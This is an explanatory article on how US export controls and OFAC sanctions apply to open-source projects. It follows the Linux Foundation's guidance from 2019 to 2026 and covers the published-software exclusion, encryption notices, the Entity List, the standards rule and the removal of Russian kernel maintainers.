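# Linux Foundation guidance on US export controls and open-source software

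## The Linux Foundation's export guidance and the US rules it explains

The Linux Foundation is a US non-profit organisation that hosts open-source projects, whose source code or designs anyone may read, change and pass on. The best known is Linux, the operating-system kernel that runs most of the world's servers. Since May 2019 the Foundation has published statements, papers and web pages on how US export law applies to such projects. Its position has barely changed. It holds that software a project publishes openly lies outside the main US export rules, so people and companies from many countries can keep building it together.

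The Foundation serves nearly 1,500 project communities, with forecast spending of just under $285 million for 2025, according to Linuxiac's *The Linux Foundation Spent $8.4 Million on the Linux Kernel Project*. Companies pay to be members, and the top tier is Platinum. In June 2018 the internet company Tencent became the second Chinese Platinum member, after the telecoms equipment maker Huawei. Jim Zemlin announced this on the Foundation's behalf in *Internet Giant Tencent Becomes Linux Foundation Platinum Member* (2018) and praised Alibaba, Baidu and JD.com as open-source leaders too.

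The Linux Foundation has to obey US export rules, but its contributors constantly send code across borders, discuss designs on international calls, and sometimes work for companies that the US government regards as a security threat. If each of those exchanges needed a government licence, its projects could not run as they do now.

### What counts as an export

The main rules are the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an office of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces. They cover more than "dual-use" goods, which have both civil and military applications, though people often describe them as dual-use controls. According to BIS's *Part 730*, the general introduction to the regulations, they also cover purely civilian items and some purely military ones. The Linux Foundation's *US Export Administration Regulations (EAR)* explains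 that an "item" can be a physical product, a piece of software, or "technology", which here means information such as a specification or a protocol.

"Export" is just as broad. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.13 Export* (2016), it includes sending an item out of the United States in any manner, whether by shipping a crate or emailing an attachment. It also includes releasing technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States, which is called a deemed export because nothing leaves the country.

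If an engineer in a California office explains an unpublished chip design to an Indian colleague, and the design is subject to the EAR, the engineer has made a deemed export of technology to India. *Part 730* includes oral briefings among its examples. The relevant country is the colleague's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency, so sharing the design with a colleague who holds a US green card is not a deemed export. Nor is sharing object code, the compiled form of software that computers run and people cannot easily read, with a colleague in the office, though emailing it to Mumbai would still be an ordinary export.

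The Linux Foundation's guide warns that making software available online for people abroad to download can also be an export. Handing over access details or a licence key can qualify too, if the person knows that this will release controlled software without authorisation. The Bureau of Industry and Security gives the narrower example of electronically transmitting *non-public* data that someone will receive abroad. A private email and an upload to a public repository both move software across a border, but the upload may fall outside the regulations altogether because they exempt published material.

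The EAR also apply to items after they leave the United States. Sending US software from Germany to a third country is a "reexport", and the rules cover some foreign-made products because they contain enough controlled US content.

### When an export needs a licence

Most exports under these rules go ahead without anyone asking permission. According to the Linux Foundation's *The EAR and Open Source Software*, an item "subject to the EAR" may be exported only if the regulations allow it without a licence, a licence exception applies, or the exporter has obtained a licence. Items that are not subject to the EAR don't have to meet any of these conditions.

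The next step for an item subject to the EAR is classification. Each entry on BIS's Commerce Control List has a five-character Export Control Classification Number (ECCN), and BIS's *Classify your item* explains the format. In 5D002, the usual code for encryption software, 5 is the broad category (telecommunications and information security), D is the product group (software), and 002 is the particular entry. An item that is subject to the EAR but fits no entry is labelled EAR99. An EAR99 item needs no licence in most situations, but it may need one if it is going to a restricted user, for a restricted use, or to a restricted destination.

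A licence requirement means that the exporter must apply to BIS and have permission in hand before sending anything. The requirement can arise in several ways:

- from the ECCN and the destination together, which the exporter looks up on a chart of countries;
- from the destination alone, as with Cuba, where virtually all exports need a licence;
- from the identity of the recipient or the intended use.

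According to the Bureau of Industry and Security, a relatively small percentage of exports under the EAR require a licence application. Many items are not on the control list, and others need a licence for only a few countries.

### The Entity List

The Entity List, maintained by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), restricts exports by recipient. It names foreign companies, research institutes, government bodies and individuals that may not receive items subject to the EAR without a licence. BIS first published the list in February 1997 to keep exports out of programmes for weapons of mass destruction, and later widened the grounds for listing to any activity contrary to US national security or foreign policy interests, according to its *Entity List FAQs* (2016, last updated November 2025). Under the BIS rule that governs the list, a committee of officials from Commerce, State, Defense,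 Energy and, where appropriate, the Treasury generally decides on additions and removals.

A listing adds a licence requirement to the ordinary ones. For many entries, it covers every item subject to the EAR, including EAR99 items, so an office program that could go to almost any other customer without a licence needs one when the customer is listed. Other entries cover only certain items. The requirement also applies when the listed party is only the purchasing agent or freight forwarder. BIS most commonly reviews applications to supply listed parties with a presumption of denial.

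The list restricts the supply of items subject to the EAR, but it does not ban all contact with a listed entity. The Bureau of Industry and Security says that a US company can deal with a listed entity, but warns that it regards every such transaction as a "red flag" that calls for caution. A US company may buy from a listed entity, though it should check that any US-origin goods reached the seller lawfully. The EAR do not in themselves forbid a bank transfer to a listed entity. A company may also run a joint project with a listed university, provided the work stays within fundamental research that the participants are free to publish. A listing cannot restrict an item that is not subject to the EAR, and the Foundation's argument about open source depends on this point.

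A listing does not currently cover a separately incorporated subsidiary by itself. On 30 September 2025, BIS issued the Affiliates Rule to extend the same restrictions automatically to any entity in which listed parties hold at least 50 percent, directly or indirectly. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) suspended the rule for a year from 10 November 2025, and the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolonged the suspension to 10 January 2027.

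### The documents, 2019 to 2026

On 16 May 2019 BIS put Huawei and 68 of its non-US affiliates on the Entity List. Four days later the Department of Commerce (2019) announced a temporary licence for limited dealings. By then people were asking the Foundation about Huawei, a Platinum member, and on 23 May the Linux Foundation (2019) replied with a short public statement. It argued that the listing concerned only activities subject to the EAR, and that published open-source software, meetings, training and membership fees are not subject to them. It also briefly covered encryption and private lists for security flaws. Some years later, when Google renewed its own membership, the Linux Foundation counted nearly 2,000 members and still named Huawei as a Platinum member.

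In July 2020 the Linux Foundation turned this reply about one company into a general guide for companies that use or develop open-source technology. *Understanding Open Source Technology & US Export Controls* (2020), which has English and Chinese text side by side, explains the EAR from the beginning and describes how to notify the government about encryption code. One section covers a control that BIS introduced in January 2020 on software for training neural networks to analyse geospatial images. The guide ends with practical advice, chiefly to keep technical discussion public.

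The Linux Foundation post that launched the paper was blunter. Its answer to the question of which open-source projects fall outside the EAR was "All of them." That was too strong even by the post's own account, since a few lines later it described an extra step for projects with encryption. The wording in the paper's 2021 version is more careful: published open-source technologies are "not ordinarily" subject to the EAR. The post also based its argument on publication alone, with no mention of Huawei or the Entity List.

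In August 2020 President Trump signed executive orders against WeChat, Tencent's messaging app, and TikTok, the video app owned by ByteDance. In *Open Source Collaboration is a Global Endeavor* (2020), dated 12 August, the Linux Foundation said it had no information to suggest that the orders would affect its analysis. After the Commerce Department announced which transactions it would prohibit, the Foundation went further and said that nothing in the orders prevented open collaboration with Tencent and ByteDance, "two valued members of our open source ecosystem". Both notes contain little argument and refer readers to the July material, which is about the EAR, whereas the orders concerned the two apps' business inside the United States. The notes are better evidence of what the Foundation wanted its members to know than of how the orders worked.

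The Linux Foundation updated its guidance in July 2021 because the regulations had changed. Before the change, a project had to send an email notice about any published encryption software under 5D002 to put it outside the EAR. *Understanding US Export Controls and Open Source Projects (2021 Update)* (2021) explains that, after the change, only software with "non-standard cryptography" still needed a notice.

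The Linux Foundation's *Navigating Global Regulations and Open Source* (2025) covers a different body of law, the sanctions run by the Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC). The Foundation published it on 29 January 2025, in response to US sanctions on Russian technology companies, which had become an issue in some projects where those companies' developers took part. OFAC keeps its own list of targets, and a company on the Entity List is not necessarily on it, so a project has to check both. The Foundation also warned that many OFAC restrictions, unlike the EAR, apply whether or not the software is public, so the reassurance it had been giving since 2019 does not extend to sanctions.

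The Linux Foundation's current export guide, *US Export Controls and Open Source Technology*, is a 2026 web edition and, by its own description, an updated version of the 2020 paper. It is part of a Linux Foundation (2026) site on legal matters for open projects, which also covers software licensing, data privacy and the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, and now includes the sanctions guide.

The largest addition to the new edition is the Linux Foundation's section *The EAR and "Standards-Related Activities"*. People who write technical standards often exchange drafts and ideas before publishing them, and some had told BIS they were unsure whether they could do this when listed companies took part. BIS responded with a series of rules, and the new section explains the latest, from July 2024. The *Introduction* now adds that sanctions, cybersecurity law and industry-specific rules may also restrict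 open collaboration. *Best Practices for Open Collaboration Communities*, which advises keeping discussions public, now cross-references the exception for standards work.

The new edition omits the section on geospatial software without explanation. In the earlier paper, the Linux Foundation had used that section to correct public accounts implying that BIS was restricting all machine-learning software. The section was the guide's only discussion of neural networks, and nothing about AI model weights has replaced it.

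The latest known version of the guidance dates from February 2026, and one of its dates is now wrong. In a footnote, the Linux Foundation gives 9 November 2026 as the end of the Affiliates Rule's suspension. That was correct at the time, but the suspension now ends two months later. The Linux Foundation also writes that it is "not aware of any current discussion" of bringing published software under the EAR. This may still be true, but the same sentence appears in the 2021 paper, so it is weak evidence about current policy.

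### The status of the guide

The guide is general information from a private organisation with a direct interest in how the rules apply to open-source software. The Linux Foundation states that its suggestions are not legal advice and strongly encourages readers to consult their own lawyers. Its reading of the regulations does not bind BIS. The guide is useful in large part because it quotes the EAR and cites specific sections, so readers can check its argument against the rules.

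The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) gives a similar warning about its own summary in *Part 730*, telling readers not to act solely on it because the controlling language is in later parts of the regulations. A company that wants an official view can ask BIS to classify an item or, under § 748.3, request an advisory opinion. BIS warns that violating the licensing requirements can bring civil or criminal penalties.

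## When open-source software counts as published

The Linux Foundation's central argument needs no special rule for open source. As the Linux Foundation sets it out, the argument combines two provisions of the EAR with one fact about how projects work:

1. Under § 734.3(b)(3), information and software that "are published" are not subject to the EAR.
2. Under § 734.7, unclassified technology or software is published once it is "available to the public without restrictions upon its further dissemination".
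3. An open-source project posts its code where anyone can download it, on terms that let anyone pass it on.
4. The code is therefore not subject to the EAR, and nobody has to ask whether sending it abroad needs a licence.

Section 734.3 of the Bureau of Industry and Security's regulations first covers everything located in the United States and every US-origin item wherever it is. Paragraph (b) then excludes certain things, including published software, patents and the results of fundamental research. Once a program is published, it doesn't matter that Americans wrote most of it or that it sits on a server in Oregon.

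The definition of "published" is also broad. According to eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published*, the government's continuously updated online text, the ways to publish include placing material in a library open to the public, distributing it without limit at a conference, and posting it on a public website. Material sold by subscription also counts if anyone may subscribe. "Unclassified" here means that the material is not an official secret, and is unrelated to classification under an ECCN.

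Only the third step depends on the project, and a project can fail it. Whether software is published depends on who can get it and whether they may pass it on. The definition doesn't mention open-source licences. If a company puts such a licence on its code but sends the code to only three customers, the code is still unpublished. Closed-source software can also pass. BIS gives free apps as a common example of publicly available software, and most of their users never see the source code. The test is harder to apply when a licence restricts use, as some licences for AI model weights do.

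The argument is valid, and its legal steps closely follow the wording of the regulations. Dispute is possible only over whether particular code has reached the public and over two exceptions in § 734.7, for encryption and for gun-making files. The Linux Foundation adds that European Union rules similarly exclude software "in the public domain" from certain controls.

### Outside the rules, or excused from a licence

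A licence exception, by contrast, applies to an item that is subject to the EAR. It lets the exporter send the item without a licence on certain conditions, which may cover the destination, the user or reports to the government. Published software doesn't need an exception because it doesn't require a licence.

Open-source encryption code moved from a licence exception to the exclusion for published software in September 2016. The Linux Foundation's *Export*, a public archive of its notices to the government, includes a June 2015 notice for OpenDaylight, a networking project, that gives the submission type as "TSU", the name of the exception. Notices from 2019 onwards cite the exclusion, § 734.3(b)(3), instead. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Encryption items not subject to the EAR* confirms that notices sent under the old exception remain valid.

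The later notices still carry an ECCN, 5D002, but including it is not an admission that the code is controlled. Under § 734.3(d), even a classification that BIS issues is not a determination that the item is subject to the EAR. Asking BIS to classify a project's code is therefore of limited use, because the classification will not settle whether the code is published.

### Source code, specifications, designs and binaries

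The Foundation lists four typical kinds of material that fall outside the EAR when a project publishes them: source code, specifications, hardware design files, and binaries (compiled programs). Source code is the clearest case. Specifications count as technology rather than software, but § 734.7 covers both.

The Foundation covers hardware in a single line, but the subject needs more care. The exemption applies only to the design files, because only technology and software can be published. A processor made from an open design is a physical product, and whoever exports it must check the rules for that product.

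Some design files do not qualify either. Under § 734.7(c), files for making certain firearms, or their frames or receivers, remain subject to the EAR when someone posts them online in a form ready to load into a 3D printer or a computer-controlled machine tool. The Foundation's list does not mention this exception. It probably affects few of the Foundation's projects, but it shows that BIS can keep a published file under control by amending the definition.

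Binaries raise no difficulty unless they contain encryption, in which case their status depends on the source code behind them.

### Encryption

Encryption software has its own rules. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 742.15 Encryption items* states that the software is controlled for its "functional capacity to encrypt information", not for any informational or theoretical value it may have. Older wording elsewhere in the EAR carries this distinction so far that a printed book of encryption source code is not subject to the regulations, while the same code on a disk is initially subject to them.

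Software under 5D002 that is still subject to the export regulations needs a licence for every destination except Canada unless an exception applies. The category is broad. The Linux Foundation's *Non-Standard Cryptography* warns that it can include software that only turns on encryption features in another product.

Publishing such code is not quite enough to free it. The Linux Foundation reduces the extra requirement to a two-part test, under which source code classified as 5D002 is not subject to the EAR if:

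- it is publicly available, which has the same meaning as "published"; and
- it either uses standard cryptography, or uses non-standard cryptography and someone has sent the government an email notice about it.

Section 734.7(b), read alone, appears to release only object code, but § 742.15(b) releases the source code. Under that section, source code is publicly available even if developers must pay a royalty on commercial products they build with it.

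The notice goes to BIS and the National Security Agency, and contains either the code's internet address or a copy of the code. A project that sends an address has to write again only if the address changes, but a project that sends a copy must send another whenever it changes the cryptographic functions. Sending the address is therefore more practical for software that changes every day.

#### The 2021 change

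The duty to send a notice has been this narrow only since 29 March 2021. The law firm Kelley Drye explains in *BIS eliminates most reporting requirements for open source and mass market encryption* that, under the older, general duty, online code that contained or merely called encryption functions often remained subject to the EAR, including its licensing rules, until its author emailed the notice. The Bureau of Industry and Security estimated in the rule that made the change, *Export Administration Regulations* (2021), that notices would fall by 80 percent.

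Some guidance still describes the old, broader notification duty. The Bureau of Industry and Security's web summary says public encryption source code is outside the EAR "once the email notification per section 742.15(b) is sent", and doesn't mention the narrower duty. The Apache Software Foundation's procedure, *Handling cryptography within an ASF release*, dates from May 2019 and still requires a notice before anyone commits 5D002 code to a public repository. Following the old procedure does no harm beyond the extra work, but a developer who reads it as current law will think the exemption is narrower than it is.

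#### What remains of non-standard cryptography

The EAR define non-standard cryptography as the use of "proprietary or unpublished cryptographic functionality". This includes algorithms and protocols that no recognised international standards body has adopted and that have "not otherwise been published". An algorithm that its inventor has published therefore doesn't count as non-standard, even if no standards body has adopted it. The Linux Foundation concludes that open-source projects will rarely contain non-standard cryptography, since publishing the code also publishes the method.

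That argument is persuasive as a prediction, but it goes too far as a rule. If posting source code always made its cryptography standard, the remaining notice duty would never apply, because it covers only publicly available source code. BIS evidently expected the duty to apply in some cases, since it estimated that a fifth of the notices would remain. "Otherwise published" may mean published somewhere other than in the code itself, such as in a paper or a specification, but the regulation does not settle the point. The Linux Foundation sensibly suggests that a project in doubt might send the notice anyway and keep proof of delivery somewhere safer than one person's email account.

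#### Object code

Once encryption source code passes the two-part test, both it and the corresponding object code are outside the EAR. A project that bundles a precompiled encryption library without making the library's source public therefore cannot rely on this rule for that library. The Linux Foundation advises maintainers to look for such libraries and, if they must distribute them, to publish the source for the same version alongside.

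#### The archive of notices

The Foundation publishes copies of its notices so that companies using the software can check them. The notice for the Linux kernel is typical and very short. Stephen Winslow sent it for the Foundation on 18 May 2019. It lists the Linux Kernel Organization as manufacturer, 5D002 as the ECCN, and the kernel's two public websites as the location of the code, but includes no technical description of the encryption.

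Dozens of other notices are also dated 18 May, a Saturday two days after BIS listed Huawei. The timing suggests some urgency, but the archive contains no explanation, and the Foundation had already sent a batch in April that included Kubernetes, a widely used system for running applications across many servers. One of the 18 May notices is for a glossary of edge-computing terms, so an entry in the archive is a sign of caution and poor evidence that a project contains controlled encryption.

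The Foundation kept sending notices after the rule narrowed. In several from May 2021, including the one for AI Fairness 360, a toolkit for finding bias in machine-learning models, the Foundation said it was "not aware of non-standard encryption" in the project. The new rule did not require notices for projects without such encryption.

### A control on software that trains neural networks

The exemption faced a direct test in January 2020 with the control on geospatial software. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Software Specially Designed To Automate the Analysis of Geospatial Imagery* (2020) created ECCN 0D521 for software designed to train a deep convolutional neural network, a type of model widely used on images, to analyse geospatial imagery and point clouds. The software had to do all of the following:

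1. give the user a graphical interface for picking out objects, such as vehicles or houses, in the imagery, so as to extract positive and negative samples;
2. reduce variation between the positive samples by normalising their scale, colour and rotation;
3. train the network to detect the object from the samples; and
4. use the trained network to find objects in other imagery by matching rotational patterns.

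The control took effect the same day. It required a licence for every destination except Canada, so a company needed permission to send an unpublished program of this kind even to Britain. The only licence exception was for certain exports by or to the US government.

The Linux Foundation's *Understanding Open Source Technology and US Export Controls* (2020) argued that the control was narrow and that publicly available software would not be subject to it in any case. On the first point, it argued that the training requirement called for a dataset as well as software, which sounded more like a commercial product than an open-source project. This argument is the weaker of the two, because the entry describes what the software can do, and the interface exists so that users can make their own samples. An open-source project could offer all four functions without shipping any data.

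The point that published software is outside the EAR is much stronger. The geospatial software rule only added an entry to a table of controlled items and left the definition of "published" alone. BIS did say the rule would "make certain items subject to the EAR", which could suggest that it was extending the regulations to new material. But when BIS decided later that month to keep firearm files controlled after publication, it amended the definition itself, in § 734.7. It made no such amendment for the geospatial software, so a version that anyone could download and share stayed outside the EAR.

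The control appears to have lapsed. It belonged to a temporary series in which an entry lasts one year and can be extended for up to two more if the United States has proposed the control to an international body. The United States proposed this one to the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 42 states that coordinate their export controls. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Export Control Classification Number 0Y521 Series Supplement* (2022), the group did not formally meet in 2020 because of the pandemic and had too little time for the proposal in 2021. The supplement extended the control to 6 January 2023, the end of its last ordinary year. A further extension would have required a formal determination by a senior Commerce official, published in the Federal Register.

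The table records no such determination. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Supplement No. 5 to Part 774*, in a version from January 2025, still gives 6 January 2023 as the date on which the software becomes EAR99 unless BIS reclassifies it or renews the entry. CustomsMobile's *Supplement No. 5 to Part 774*, checked in June 2026, is the same, with no amendment since January 2022. The entry's presence in the table does little to show that it is still in force, since the table also retains an epoxy whose date passed in 2016. Unpublished versions have therefore probably been EAR99, and so still subject to the EAR, since January 2023. This may be why the Foundation dropped the subject from its 2026 guide.

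### One project, three outcomes

Suppose a group of US developers maintains Fieldsync, a fictional library that lets survey crews share maps between phones. It encrypts the maps with AES, a standard public algorithm.

Fieldsync's source code is published because anyone can download it from the public repository and its software licence lets anyone pass it on. If its encryption puts it under 5D002, it must also pass the second part of the test, which it does without a notice because AES is standard cryptography. The source code is therefore outside the EAR, and so are the compiled installers as long as the matching source is public. The developers need neither an export licence nor a licence exception for downloads in Brazil or China.

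Three of the developers now design their own cipher in a private copy of the repository, which they share with a contractor in Brazil. The public cannot see this code, so it is not published, even if it carries an open-source licence. It is encryption software subject to the EAR, and sending it to Brazil requires an export licence or a licence exception. If the code contained no encryption, it might well be EAR99 and need no export licence for the contractor, but it would still be subject to the EAR, as unpublished technical exchanges generally can be.

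Section 734.7(a)(5) protects some material that an author intends to publish, such as a manuscript or an algorithm submitted to a journal's reviewers or the organisers of an open conference. It does not obviously cover a private branch that programmers share among themselves, even if they intend to publish it later. Merging the branch into the public repository makes that code publicly available, but nothing in § 734.7 retroactively excuses the earlier transfer. Because no standards body has adopted their cipher and no paper describes it, the developers would be wise to email BIS and the National Security Agency when they publish.

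A US company then builds a paid navigation app on the public version of Fieldsync and keeps its own source code secret. The Linux Foundation states that its conclusions cover only the open-source project, and that companies distributing closed products or closed modifications must assess their own compliance. BIS likewise holds that an encryption product is not publicly available merely because it "incorporates or calls to" open-source code, and that the company has to evaluate the new item as a whole.

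If the app meets the criteria for mass-market software, the company can classify it as 5D992.c, which frees it from the stricter encryption controls but leaves it subject to the EAR. The company would still need a licence to supply the app to many of the companies on the Entity List. If the company then offers the app to everyone as a free download, BIS treats it as publicly available and outside the EAR, even though the source code is still secret.

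If a German company built the same app in Germany, the main question would be how much controlled US content the app contains. Fieldsync's published encryption source code would not add to that total, because under the 2021 rule, source code that has met the conditions of § 742.15(b) does not count as controlled US content.

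## Working with listed and sanctioned companies

In its May 2019 statement on Huawei, the Linux Foundation said that the EAR did not cover open-source code, collaboration on that code, meetings, training or fees. It concluded that Huawei's listing "should have no impact on our communities".

This holds for the code because it is published, and the same reasoning covers public collaboration. Suppose a Huawei engineer posts a patch (a proposed change to the code) on a public mailing list and a US maintainer replies with a correction. The reply goes to an employee of a listed company and may contain technology, but any technology in it is published because anyone can read the mailing list and pass the reply on.

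Fees are simpler still, because the EAR control goods, software and technology, and a membership fee is none of these.

The 2019 statement gave no reason for including meetings and training. In its 2020 guide, the Linux Foundation reasoned that activities unrelated to any item within the scope of the EAR are not subject to the regulations. Its examples were meetings about business matters, event planning and marketing. That reasoning doesn't cover a closed engineering meeting where someone explains an unpublished design, or a private course on unpublished technology, so the 2019 statement was too broad on these two points.

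Two other organisations that host open-source projects were slightly more careful. Shaposhnik, in *Statement by The Apache Software Foundation regarding US Federal Register Notice*, wrote that attending "open" meetings was not subject to the EAR, and the Eclipse Foundation used almost the same sentence. The extra word matters because § 734.7 covers only meetings open to the interested public. Neither organisation listed training among the unaffected activities. But the three statements are not independent legal opinions, because Apache thanked the Linux Foundation and the law firm DLA Piper for legal counsel.

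A meeting or mailing list can be open in this sense even if people have to pay to join. The Federal Register's *Standards-Related Activities and the Export Administration Regulations* (2024), the notice of a later BIS rule, includes BIS's reply to an organisation that releases its technical standards only to members. BIS said that publication does not depend on cost or membership, provided that any interested member of the public could pay the dues and join. Members must also be free to pass the material on, so material covered by a confidentiality agreement would not count as published.

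### Private discussions and security lists

The Linux Foundation advises projects to keep technical conversations public and to publish the decisions and outcomes of private ones, because technical information exchanged privately may not count as publicly available.

This is good advice, but it does not make private exchanges safe. If a US engineer emails a Huawei engineer three possible designs and the project later publishes one, the other two remain unpublished. Because Huawei's listing covers every item subject to the EAR, sending the email could require a licence even if the designs were only EAR99.

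Security flaws are the hardest case because attackers can exploit a flaw if a project announces it before users have a fix. A few of the Foundation's projects therefore run private pre-disclosure lists, which send details and patches to companies known to use the software, typically within the two weeks before publication. In 2019 the Linux Foundation said that § 734.7(a)(5) permitted this, since the patches would become public once the project's committers, the people who approve changes, accepted them.

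Besides manuscripts and algorithms, the provision as the eCFR gives it covers "some other representation of knowledge" submitted with the intention that it will become public if accepted. A patch could plausibly be a representation of knowledge, and the project does intend to publish it. The difficulty is the recipients. The provision names three groups:

- "co-authors, editors, or reviewers of journals, magazines, newspapers or trade publications";
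- researchers conducting fundamental research;
- organisers of open conferences or other open gatherings.

A company that receives a patch to protect its customers is not clearly one of the recipients listed in § 734.7. The committers resemble editors, and a company that tests the patch and reports problems resembles a reviewer, but most companies on the pre-disclosure list are there to prepare their own products. The Foundation could best reply that § 734.7 introduces its list of forms of publication with "such as", so other forms may qualify. But the general test is that the material "has been made available to the public", and the purpose of a pre-disclosure list is to delay that. Patches to encryption software must also meet the separate requirement of public availability in § 734.7(b) and § 742.15(b).

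The 2019 claim is therefore arguable but weak. The Foundation's later advice is more cautious. Since July 2020 its guides have suggested that projects consider publishing security exchanges once fixes are available. The current advice on this point no longer cites § 734.7(a)(5). Publishing afterwards limits how much stays secret, but it does not settle the status of the exchange during those two weeks. A project that wanted certainty could leave listed companies off the list until release, but their customers would be exposed for longer.

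### The standards rule of July 2024

Private exchanges were also the problem for people who write technical standards, such as mobile-phone protocols. Publishing the finished standard does not solve this, because engineers discuss many ideas that never reach the final text.

The temporary licence that followed Huawei's listing covered work on 5G standards. In June 2020 a BIS rule allowed companies to release certain technology to Huawei in standards organisations. The rule did not cover other listed companies, and according to the Federal Register, US companies stopped sharing information in standards bodies where those listed companies were present. Standards bodies also began to see the United States as a poor place to hold meetings.

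In September 2022 BIS extended the permission to other companies on the Entity List, but only those whose licence requirement referred solely to § 744.11, the general provision for listed entities. BIS had added more than 400 entities under other provisions since June 2020. One organisation told BIS that, without a broader rule, it expected its legal department to keep it out of any meeting that listed parties might attend.

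The July 2024 rule took a different approach. Instead of permitting releases to particular companies, BIS took the releases outside the EAR altogether, so the recipient's place on the Entity List no longer matters. It reasoned that losing US influence over standards was a greater threat to national security than the limited release of "low-level" technology. Under § 734.10(b), a release of technology or software is not subject to the EAR if it meets three conditions:

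1. It is for a standards-related activity, which includes developing, revising, interpreting, implementing or testing conformity with a standard.
2. The technology or software is EAR99, is controlled only for anti-terrorism reasons, or falls within specified encryption entries.
3. The standard is already published, or the participants intend to publish it.

The Linux Foundation suggests keeping documents such as meeting minutes to show that participants intended to publish. It also notes that the exclusion depends on the activity rather than the organisation. BIS declined to exempt everything done inside a recognised standards body, and outsiders who apply a published standard can also use the exclusion.

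The exclusion doesn't cover physical goods, more tightly controlled technology, or work on a standard that a company intends to keep secret. It also doesn't treat ordinary open-source development as standards work, so it doesn't exempt, for example, a private discussion about the layout of a photo editor's menus.

The rule may help some security lists. The Linux Foundation reads it as covering disclosures of flaws related to standards, and "plugfests", where competing vendors privately test whether their products work together. Commenters had raised both, and BIS replied sympathetically but did not explicitly rule on either, so the Foundation writes only that BIS "appears to have endorsed" this view. The argument is strongest for a flaw in how a program implements a published protocol, since the definition expressly includes implementation. It is much weaker for an ordinary programming error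 in a part of the software that has little to do with any standard. Much of the Linux kernel implements some standard, and § 734.10(b) does not specify how close the connection must be.

### Companies owned by listed companies

A project that needs to exchange something unpublished also has to know whom the Entity List covers. DLA Piper's *Expansion of end-user controls to cover affiliates* (2025) explains that under BIS's older approach, a listing extended only to foreign entities that were not legally distinct from the listed company, such as branch offices.

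The Affiliates Rule of September 2025 replaced this with the 50 percent ownership test. Skadden's *BIS Suspends Affiliates Rule for One Year* (2025) notes that the test adds listed owners' shares together. If one listed company owned 30 percent of a chip designer and another owned 20 percent, the designer would face the restrictions even though neither controlled it. The test also counts owners on BIS's list of military end users and those under certain Treasury sanctions programmes, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *BIS Expands Entity List Controls to All Unlisted Foreign Affiliates*.

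The rule was in force for about six weeks before the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) suspended it as part of a trade deal with China. In November 2026, BIS extended the suspension by two months, to 10 January 2027. *China extends pause on US tariffs, unreliable entity list measures* (Ma, 2026), in the Chinese state newspaper *Global Times*, reports that China also extended several of its own suspensions by the same period, including its suspension of export controls on 16 American entities. BIS gave no reason for the two-month length, but the matching dates suggest that the rule's return depends more on the trade talks than on its merits as an export control. BIS has not withdrawn the rule and says it will consider public comments in later rulemaking.

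The rule's return would not affect published code, which any affiliate could still download, but it would make private work harder. A maintainer who wanted to share an unpublished design with a contributor abroad would have to find out who owned the contributor's employer, directly or indirectly.

### Why sanctions are different

The main sanctions list kept by the Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) is the Specially Designated Nationals and Blocked Persons (SDN) List. Its restrictions also apply to any entity that listed people or companies own by 50 percent or more, directly or indirectly. The Linux Foundation warned in its January 2025 guide that searching the list is not enough, because these entities may not be named on it and because some sanctions cover whole countries, such as Iran, or regions, such as Crimea, which are not listed. OFAC's search tool also returns names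 from other lists with different restrictions, so a match may not be on the SDN List.

The guide describes the rules as "strict liability", meaning a developer can break them without knowing they exist. The rules generally apply to US citizens and US-based organisations wherever they are, and can also apply to other people who deal in US-origin goods or services, or in US dollars.

The largest difference is that the EAR control items, while OFAC sanctions prohibit transactions with a target. Taking an item outside the EAR therefore removes the problem under those rules, but the guide warns that the transactions prohibited by sanctions can include providing a service. A US maintainer who helps a sanctioned company's engineer diagnose a fault may be providing one, even if the whole conversation is public.

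Most sanctions programmes exempt "informational materials", and the Linux Foundation believes that OFAC generally treats open-source code as such. On this view, a developer may receive an unsolicited patch from a sanctioned company, judge it on its merits, improve it and apply it. The exemption covers only existing code, so the developer should not ask the company's engineer to write or change anything. *Key Points for Developers*, the current version of the Foundation's advice, says that going back and forth with the engineer "would likely cross the line".

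The guide also warns projects not to sign a contributor licence agreement (CLA), a contract about rights in the contributed code, with a sanctioned company. It advises them to be wary of patches that directly benefit such a company. Its example is a driver that makes the fictional AcmeSDN's processor work with the project's software. The driver would be a problem even if AcmeSDN paid someone in another country to send it.

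The warning about drivers is harder to justify than the one about contracts. If a memory bug fix is informational material because it is source code, a processor driver would seem to be too. The Foundation seems concerned that accepting and maintaining the driver would serve AcmeSDN's business, but it cites no regulation or OFAC decision that distinguishes drivers from bug fixes on that basis. It acknowledges that OFAC has not yet issued clear guidance on open source, so its advice is a cautious interpretation of rules not written with open source in mind.

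### The removal of Russian kernel maintainers

These rules had already affected the Linux kernel. In October 2024 Greg Kroah-Hartman, who maintains the kernel's stable releases, removed a group of developers from the MAINTAINERS file, which names the people responsible for each part of the kernel. Slashdot's *US Blocks Open Source 'Help' From These Countries* reports that there were eleven, all Russian. The only reason given in the public record of the change was "various compliance requirements". Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, then attributed the removals to sanctions on Russia.

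One of the eleven, Serge Semin, wrote to the kernel's mailing lists that he had repeatedly asked a senior maintainer what the requirements were and had received no explanation. On 24 October, the kernel developer James Bottomley replied, apologising for how the project had handled the matter and summarising the legal advice behind it (Bottomley, 2024). The advice was that people could not be in the MAINTAINERS file if their employer was on the SDN List, was subject to an OFAC programme, or was owned or controlled by a listed company. Bottomley said Semin's employer was on the list. He added that the kernel's infrastructure and many of its maintainers were in the United States, and that he hoped the removals would satisfy the Treasury without the project also having to remove existing patches.

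heise online's *Dismissed Linux maintainers* concluded from this message that all the removed developers worked directly or indirectly for sanctioned companies, and that the project had not acted against Russians in general. The message supports the policy but confirms the facts only for Semin. An answer on Open Source Stack Exchange points out that he had recently used an email address at Baikal Electronics, a Russian company on OFAC's list.

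The project did not ban all contributions from the people affected. According to The Insider, Kroah-Hartman privately told another developer that the change affected only maintainers. That distinction fits the Foundation's later guide reasonably well, because a maintainer has to review other people's work and discuss it with them, while an occasional contributor can send a patch and leave.

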